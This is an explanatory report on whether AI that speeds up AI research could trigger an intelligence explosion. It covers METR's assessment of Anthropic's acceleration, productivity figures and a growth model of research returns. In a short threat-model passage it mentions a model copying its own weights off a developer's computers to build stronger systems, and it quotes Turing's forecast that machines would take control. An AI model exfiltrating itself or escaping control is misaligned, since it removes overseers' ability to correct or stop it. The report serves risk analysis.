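# Catastrophic risk from AI that speeds up AI research: intelligence explosions and leaked models

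## How AI models are built, and what it means for AI to speed that up

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing, according to the *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published in November 2026. AI research automation means handing AI systems the AI research and development tasks that people used to do.

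Better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI. If this feedback loop ran fast enough, AI could become far more powerful within months, and some researchers think the result could be catastrophic. Others expect the loop to slow as the research gets harder. Much of the disagreement is about how companies build models, particularly which steps hold up the rest.

### From a research idea to a released model

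Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. Most are large language models, which take in text and produce text. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser.

The work begins with research ideas. A researcher might suspect that a different mix of training text, or a change to the model's internal structure, would give a better model for the same money. A company always has more ideas than it can test, so much of a researcher's skill lies in choosing among them. AI can already help a little with this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, and in some cases beat human experts.

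The researcher then runs small experiments, which involve writing code, gathering data, and comparing a miniature model trained with the change to one trained without it. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, or it can mean spreading the job across many machines and watching for failures. The researcher uses the results to come up with new ideas and repeats the process. This only works if what helps a small model also helps a large one, which is often but not always true.

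The changes that survive go into a large training run, or pretraining. The model starts as a huge collection of numbers with more or less random values. The computers give it a stretch of text, have it guess what comes next, and adjust the numbers slightly so that the right answer becomes more likely. They do this over trillions of words. A run of this kind can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

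The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the company trains it further. In this post-training, the model learns partly by imitating good examples and partly through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) explains this reinforcement learning for a lay audience. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training then makes the patterns in successful attempts more common. The method suits mathematics and code particularly well because programs can check answers in those fields. Code is also a large part of what AI researchers produce, so models have improved fastest at some of the skills used to build them.

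Finally, the company tests the model and releases it, either to the public or only to its own staff. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that developed it, often before or without releasing it publicly. A model that no one outside the company has seen can therefore already be helping to build its successor. The stages also overlap. While one model is in its large training run, other teams are testing ideas for the next.

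### Weights and compute

A trained AI model is made up of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A glossary in CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* describes them as representing the model's knowledge. Developers spend a great deal of money on chips and salaries to produce the weights, but copying them is about as easy as copying any other very large file. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model. They can also alter the weights, for instance to remove the trained habit of refusing harmful requests, so refusals give limited protection in an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published.

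Nearly every stage uses computing power, or "compute", on specialised chips. Training compute is used to create or improve a model. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, whether for a customer with a question or for an agent that writes code inside the company. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas before they go into a full training run. These three uses largely compete for the same chips.

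An AI agent that proposes an experiment runs on inference compute, but the experiment itself needs experiment compute. A company could run a million such agents and still lack the machines to test all their ideas. Confusing the two kinds of compute can also lead people to misread figures on AI progress. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that an improvement that doesn't come from more training compute may still owe a lot to spending on chips. He notes that the AI systems that do research run on inference compute, which every leading company has increased enormously.

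### Why software feeds back faster than hardware

Software progress means getting better AI on the same hardware, through better algorithms, data, code and methods. Hardware progress means more or better chips. AI can contribute to both, but the two kinds of improvement feed back into AI research at very different speeds.

Suppose an AI system finds a way to run a model of the same ability on half the compute. The company can use the method almost at once, and the same chips can then run twice as many AI workers to look for further savings. If the system instead finds a better chip design, somebody has to manufacture the chip in quantity and build and power a data centre to put it in, which usually takes years. Chan, Winter and colleagues give this difference in speed as a main reason to watch software first.

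"Almost immediately" applies once the improved system exists. A software idea that only helps in a new model still has to wait for a training run. Developers can partly avoid that wait by giving an existing model more post-training, though nobody knows how much improvement this can bring.

### Good's argument, and Turing before him

The idea that machines might improve beyond human reach is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, predicted that machine thinking would "outstrip our feeble powers" soon after it started, and that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, treats this as a forecast about machines that learn and improve. It credits the more specific idea that machines would design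 better machines to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing.

Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an article that most later writers date to 1965. It takes only a few sentences there. Laid out in steps, with the fourth one supplied because Good leaves it unspoken, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
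2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on down the line.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that this first machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. But the article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

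Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault, since they mostly unpack a definition. The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. An explosion needs gains that hold steady or grow from one round to the next, but step 4 establishes only that each machine can design a better one, not how much better or how soon. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5% more capable, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on its maker, as step 4 requires, but none is ever much more than a fifth more capable than the first.

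Good had seen some of this. In an earlier version of the argument, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he allowed that machine intelligence might have a limit, though he thought this unlikely. He also wondered whether a selfish machine would want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. An editor's note at the end adds that some scientific problems may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than had ever happened in any science, and his guess for the date was 1978. He was badly wrong about the date, which is evidence that he misjudged how hard the first machine would be to build, but doesn't settle what would follow once someone built it.

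Present-day versions of the argument have a weaker first premise. A system that matches good researchers at AI research would be enough for AI to start improving AI, even if it didn't beat everyone at everything. Defining exactly what is supposed to explode has proved harder. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers credits the basic argument to Good, and in a talk he recast it as a series of transitions from AI to "AI+" to "AI++", each of which happens unless something prevents it. A commentator for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) heard the talk and complained that Chalmers would not define any of the three terms. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to much of today's debate.

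### Five things that are easy to confuse

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of what AI companies are doing now. Some observers see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see engineers using tools, as they always have. Both groups can cite real figures, partly because the figures measure different things.

**The share of code that AI writes** is the easiest to count. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts its own share above 90%. But the share only measures who wrote the code, so a company could reach 90% while producing the same software at the same speed as before.

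**The productivity of one researcher** is how much more useful work a person gets done with AI than without it. It can be measured in several ways. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that in the first half of 2026, AI wrote just over 80% of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the typical respondent to a staff survey claimed about four times the output. Anthropic cautioned that such figures probably overstate the gain. Survey answers are especially unreliable. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

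**The pace of capability progress** is how fast successive models improve on a fixed yardstick. Acceleration is a rise in that pace compared with either an earlier period or the same period without AI help. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, describes METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers tasks that are easy to measure. Salvaggio objects that reinforcement learning on checkable answers improves performance on just such tasks, so the gains needn't extend to the other abilities a self-improving system would need. This limits what the estimate can show about research as a whole, though AI research includes a great many checkable tasks.

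**Full automation** concerns who does AI research, which involves more than writing code. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, divide the handover to AI into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions such as what to investigate and whether to deploy a new model. They consider automation full only when AI systems have both the ability and the authority to do all three without people. They say AI systems already do nearly all of the work and are quickly taking over the reviewing, while people still make the large decisions.

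Most people also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean full automation, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human work, and the successors do the same. But the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that some companies apply the term to any contribution AI makes to better models. By that definition, recursive self-improvement would already be years old. Ball's essay distinguishes weak recursion, where a technology is an input to making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, where it plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Weak recursion is ordinary; for example, iron tools helped make more iron. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion.

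AI could substantially accelerate AI research well before fully automating it, a possibility that METR faulted Anthropic's risk report for overlooking. Full automation also wouldn't speed up research if the AI researchers were as slow and as costly as the people they replaced.

**An intelligence explosion** is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Doubling the pace would not be enough, since two years of progress would still take one year. A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from software progress alone, without more or better chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. They calculate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, with running costs like those of today's systems, one leading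 developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. It is harder to estimate how much faster research would go with a workforce of that size.

### A company where AI writes the code and nothing speeds up

A company's AI could write nearly all of its code without its models improving any faster than before. Some simple, invented numbers show how this can happen.

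Suppose the company used to need 100 days to find, test and confirm one worthwhile improvement. Writing code took 20 of those days. The other 80 were spent waiting for experiments and training runs to finish, and while people worked out what the results meant and what to try next. If AI now writes the code almost instantly, the whole process still takes about 80 days, and even faster code-writing can't shorten it further.

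Then suppose that the easy improvements have gone, and the next one takes a quarter more work of every kind. The 80 days become 100 again. The company's models improve at the same pace as last year, even though the way it writes code has changed greatly. Without AI, the harder improvement would have taken 125 days, so the company is clearly faster than it would be without AI help, but no faster than it was in the earlier period. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that the whole industry now needs more automation just to keep up its current pace.

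Staff may also lose the 20 days to checking what the AI wrote. Or much of the extra code may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, slightly useful but irrelevant to the next model.

A flat record of this kind is only mildly reassuring about the future. Pistillo and colleagues stress that a research process runs no faster than its slowest stage, and that at Anthropic the slowest stage is often a person. The company reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Handing the remaining human steps to AI would therefore speed up research more than handing over the code did. In the invented company, cutting the first 20 days from 100 made work 25% faster. Cutting another 20 from the remaining 80 would make it 33% faster, and 20 more after that would make it 50% faster. Eventually only computing time would be left, which more AI labour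 can't simply remove. A company can thus have AI write most of its code for some time with little speedup, and then speed up noticeably when AI takes over the last few human tasks.

### Two routes to catastrophe

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes two main ways that automating AI research could lead to disaster. In the first, a developer's own AI systems speed up AI progress so much that dangerous abilities, for example in weapons development or cyberattacks, arrive before governments have recognised the threat or prepared for it.

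The other is weight leakage, meaning that a model's weights end up with anyone the developer did not intend to have them. If the model is good at AI research, a thief could use it to build stronger systems outside the developer's control, and a model that had copied itself off the developer's computers might do the same on its own.

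## How much AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

Both routes start from an AI system that makes AI research much faster, and by late 2026 at least one company may have such a system. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause. They had to leave most of their best evidence out of the public version of their report. Statistics that AI companies publish about themselves partly support this conclusion. Figures on how well AI does real work inside those companies seem at first to contradict it.

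### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

About two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no money, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

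METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal information than outsiders normally do. METR's list of the data, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, and internal surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe.

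The main measurement that METR could publish is based on test scores. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number per model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Some of the newest scores come from three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

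METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it couldn't publish, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise METR. The team hadn't expected this, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out and progress also depends on growth in compute, so a marked acceleration needs some other input to grow very fast. Most METR staff on the project now accept the estimate, but they still disagree among themselves.

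METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that could prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant one. But its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it warns that it may have missed important ones.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

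Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

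The roadmap argument is reasonable, since a list of what most speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to do the same, but it also serves the interests of a company with competitors. METR acknowledges that readers have to take its word for a good deal, and that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which both its own researchers and Anthropic's struggled to reconcile, so the redactions probably don't conceal one decisive number.

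### Whether progress has really doubled

METR repeated the analysis of test scores with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, though Rodriguez says almost every version came out near 2. The version that includes models from all developers is an important exception, at 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were at the time, which would mean some of the later rise is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make 1.4 too low.

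The philosopher Toby Ord has a different objection, which Rodriguez considers the strongest. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much bigger training run than their predecessors, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If you allow for the jump, the line after it is only about 1.4 times as steep as the line before. A steeper line suggests that the faster pace will continue, but a jump doesn't repeat until somebody pays for another much bigger run.

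Several people have redrawn METR's graph to see whether this works. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the old one, but not if the slope stays the same. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased versions have the same dates as public models and score within two points of them, and thinks they are different stages of the same underlying models. If so, the graph has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

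But the unreleased models strengthen METR's case. Zvi points out that a single jump at Mythos could explain the data from the public models alone. That explanation no longer holds once the internal models are added, and the estimate rises to about 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 Anthropic published earlier. Rodriguez reports that Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, examined the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced.

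No choice of shape for the trend line is neutral. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares many candidates, including a straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and an exponential curve. With a year of data and a handful of models, several of these can fit the data reasonably well. The public scores support an acceleration of perhaps 1.4 to 2 times, and METR's estimate is near the top of that range because of evidence that outsiders can't see. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has similarly defended METR by saying that the scores were never its main reason for believing in the doubling.

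### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR doubts they can explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

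nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, offered a rival explanation after METR's assessment came out, in a comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's line also became about twice as steep, but in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that change to AI coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's line didn't steepen this way in 2024, but it did by a similar amount a year later. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the same training method later.

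This objection is good, partly because it weakens the argument from persistence. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and AI agents can't have contributed much to it, at least at first. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about what has sustained the pace since then. Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons on this point. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

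If METR's two central figures are right, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not 1.9 times. By those figures, Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its historical pace, and AI supplied 80% of the 0.9 gain, or 0.72. Other causes supplied the remaining 0.18, so without AI Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times its historical pace. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives about 1.6.

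The same sum with other inputs gives a sense of how uncertain the answer is:

| Current pace (historical pace = 1) | AI's share of the gain | Pace without AI's share | AI multiplies the pace by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 80% | 1.40 | 2.1 |

The calculation assumes that the causes add up, so that taking AI away would leave the other 20% of the gain untouched. If they multiply instead, AI's factor is 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7, which is close to the additive result. The calculation also assumes that AI contributed nothing to the historical pace, but Anthropic's engineers were already using AI before October 2025. Compared with a company that had no AI help, the factor should therefore be somewhat higher.

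### The companies' own measurements

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported the eightfold rise in code per engineer. The timing of the rise is more informative than its size, because it follows changes in what the models could do. Code per engineer stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code rather than only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

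Two other Anthropic measurements, both reported by Tom's Hardware, concern the quality of the work. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This task matters to AI developers, but the result doesn't mean that training a model has become 52 times cheaper, because a company's real training code has usually had experts working on it for years. The test also has a clear measure of success, which suits current models well.

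Anthropic has also measured how much of its research Claude does from start to finish. According to Rodriguez, the share rose from almost nothing at the beginning of 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. This is a more useful measure, but the share could represent a quarter of the important work or many small tasks.

OpenAI's figures look similar. The company, which aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, described its internal use of AI in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* cites one figure from that account: OpenAI's research organisation now uses 3.1 days of work by agents for every day of work by a person. This ratio measures only how much agent labour goes in, so a company could triple it by running agents on tasks that nobody would have paid a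 person to do.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss comes closer to measuring results. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI released the record in November 2026 as perplexity, another way to express loss. Zvi mentions in *AI #196* that OpenAI also called on other developers to publish theirs and proposed using the measure to pace AI development.

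Standard scaling laws relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. They imply that each further reduction in loss takes more resources than the last, so the decline should slow. If the loss of a developer's models started falling faster, that would be good evidence that its progress in pretraining had sped up. It would be weaker evidence about AI's part in the change, because the loss curve doesn't show whether people or AI found the improvements. There is also no reliable way to convert a fall in loss into a gain in ability.

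### Why staff estimates mislead

Anthropic's staff think AI helps them much more than these measurements suggest. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI makes them around 12 times as productive. That is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR's best-known experiment gives reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

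Tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% slowdown is out of date. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, even on only some of their tasks. This probably makes AI look less helpful than it is, since the people who gain most from it are likely to stay away (METR, 2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much more. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented the failed experiment as proof of an 18% gain.

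It is also unclear what "12 times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for an earlier Anthropic figure of four times. Under this test, the figure is right if Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether and instead have its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. The post calls it very unlikely that AI was already worth that much. An engineer who reports being 12 times as productive may mean only that they finish one kind of task in a twelfth of the time, which is a much weaker claim.

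Even so, a very large gain per researcher is compatible with a doubling of progress. Cotra's calculation runs as follows:

1. Better models come from better software and from more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If total progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the extra, so it must improve three times as fast. If software used to supply two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for doubt about METR's figures and uses a range of 2 to 3.
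2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that software progress grows with the square root of labour. To go two to three times as fast, a company then needs four to nine times as much effective labour.
3. As the easier ideas run out, the company needs still more labour to keep up the new pace. This brings Cotra to a gain of perhaps ten times today.

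Ten is close to the 12 that staff report, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. I don't think the match deserves much weight, because the second step depends largely on an assumption about how much labour matters.

If labour counted for two thirds instead of half, a threefold rise in software progress would need only about five times the labour. The calculation shows that staff reports of very large gains can be accurate even if the overall pace has risen only modestly.

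### What AI systems manage on their own

METR also measures AI systems' time horizons by giving them tasks and recording how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, and the stricter 80% horizon requires success 80% of the time. These horizons have grown exponentially for years, and forecasters often extrapolate this trend to predict when AI will handle projects that take a person months.

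The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between individuals would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The measurements are also getting more difficult as the models improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

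In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with the forecasts that rely on such horizons. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict. He argues that tests favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real research includes many that it can't. He is probably right about the level of ability, but his evidence is less conclusive about the rate of improvement. If staff give the agents harder work as the agents get better, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the agents' ability. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so his comparison can't directly test METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace.

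### How the findings fit together

Naam's finding and METR's assessment conflict less than they first appear to. METR heard that the acceleration at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting people, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. One researcher described colleagues giving Claude ten ideas to see which ones worked. When a person supplies the ideas and recognises the good result, agents can speed up research a good deal even if they can't carry out a long project alone.

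The size of the acceleration is harder to determine. OpenAI's slow growth on messy internal tasks and Anthropic's doubling on well-specified ones could mean that the two companies differ, or that AI is improving fastest at tasks whose results are easiest to check. If the second explanation is right, METR's figure is too high as a measure of general research ability. But test scores can also understate ability. Rodriguez notes that improvement on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even as AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

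A reasonable estimate is that AI makes Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks 1.3 to 2 times as fast as it would be without AI. That is more than many specialists expected. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced AI, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026 and says he was seriously wrong. The estimated speedup is still far short of an intelligence explosion, which would fit years of progress into months. METR says it can't rule out a much faster pace within six months, particularly since researchers reported early signs that AI is making significant contributions on its own.

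## When the feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

A developer that progresses 1.3 to 2 times as fast with AI's help won't necessarily keep speeding up. Each improvement in AI software gives the developer better or more AI researchers to work on the next one, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. The loop accelerates if the first effect is larger and fades if the second is. Economists modeled these two effects long before AI could do any research, and most recent work on software-driven intelligence explosions uses a version of their model.

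### The growth model

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that fields including computer chips, farming and medicine needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. By their count, doubling the density of chips took over 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Chan, Winter and colleagues apply the same kind of model to AI:

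dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is software quality. If a new method lets a developer get the same results from half the compute, A doubles.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is effective research labour, meaning all the research work that people and AI systems do, counted in human researchers.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a value below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
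- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

The model leaves out compute and data for simplicity. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that better software also means more research labour. The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

1. Assume that labour rises in proportion to software quality, since more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Then E = kA, where k is a constant.
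2. Put kA in place of E. The equation becomes dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β).
3. Divide both sides by A to get the growth rate, which is the proportion by which A rises in a given time: k^λ × A^(λ−β).
4. As A rises, this growth rate goes up if λ is larger than β, stays the same if they are equal, and goes down if λ is smaller.

In a fully automated loop, each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, but it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates when the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1, and slows when they are below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the first outcome "foom" and the second "fizzle", using Ajeya Cotra's terms. In a fizzle the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

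### Seventeen months or seventy-eight

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three subfields of AI. The difference between them is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

The first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The second then takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months. By then software quality is 512 times higher and progress is more than ten times as fast, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

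If λ is instead 0.8 and everything else stays the same, each doubling takes about 1.16 times as long as the last. Nine doublings take about 78 months, and by the end progress has slowed to roughly a quarter of its original pace.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Final pace (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 |
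| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 25 months | 3.4 |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | 40 months | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 116% | 78 months | 0.27 |

The first two rows have the same r, but the loop in the second speeds up much less. The ratio of λ to β determines whether a loop accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between them. The 17-month figure therefore relies on a λ of 1.40, which is hard to believe. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose paper *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is the source of these estimates, accept that the data can't determine λ and β separately, but they hope the ratio is more reliable.

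The total time also depends on the length of the first doubling. In one of their calculations, Ho and Whitfill assume that software efficiency triples each year, which makes the first doubling take about 7.6 months instead of 4.5. All nine doublings would then take about 29 months. That would still be a dramatic acceleration, but it would give governments an extra year.

### Where the estimates of r come from

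In work published by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing how fast research effort and software quality have grown. If effort doubles and quality quadruples, r is 2. They measured effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For quality, they used existing estimates of how quickly training in each field has become more efficient.

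Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The ranges they think have a 90% chance of containing the true value are wide. They are 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, and 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7 for the other two fields. Only the range for language models lies wholly above the threshold, and its lower end is just barely above it.

The data behind these numbers are limited. No year-by-year record of software quality exists, only an average growth rate for each field, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress. Reasoning models may well have broken that pattern. Paper counts also leave out much of what companies do, such as training models, and ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that draws heavily on computer vision.

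To avoid relying on papers, Ho and Whitfill tried a second method based on OpenAI's own growth. From late 2022, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With compute weighted at two thirds and labour at one third, roughly how OpenAI divides its research spending, research inputs grew slightly more than threefold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts r at about 0.96, just inside the range where the feedback loop fades.

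But that result depends heavily on the rate of software progress. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume in their example, it grows more than sixfold a year, and the same calculation gives an r of about 1.6. Switching from one published estimate of the rate to another is therefore enough to move r across the threshold.

### Which way the estimates could be wrong

The main reason to think these estimates are too high is that compute was growing throughout the period they cover. Some of what looks like software progress may have depended on that growth. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. In a software-driven explosion the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, so improvements of this kind would bring smaller gains.

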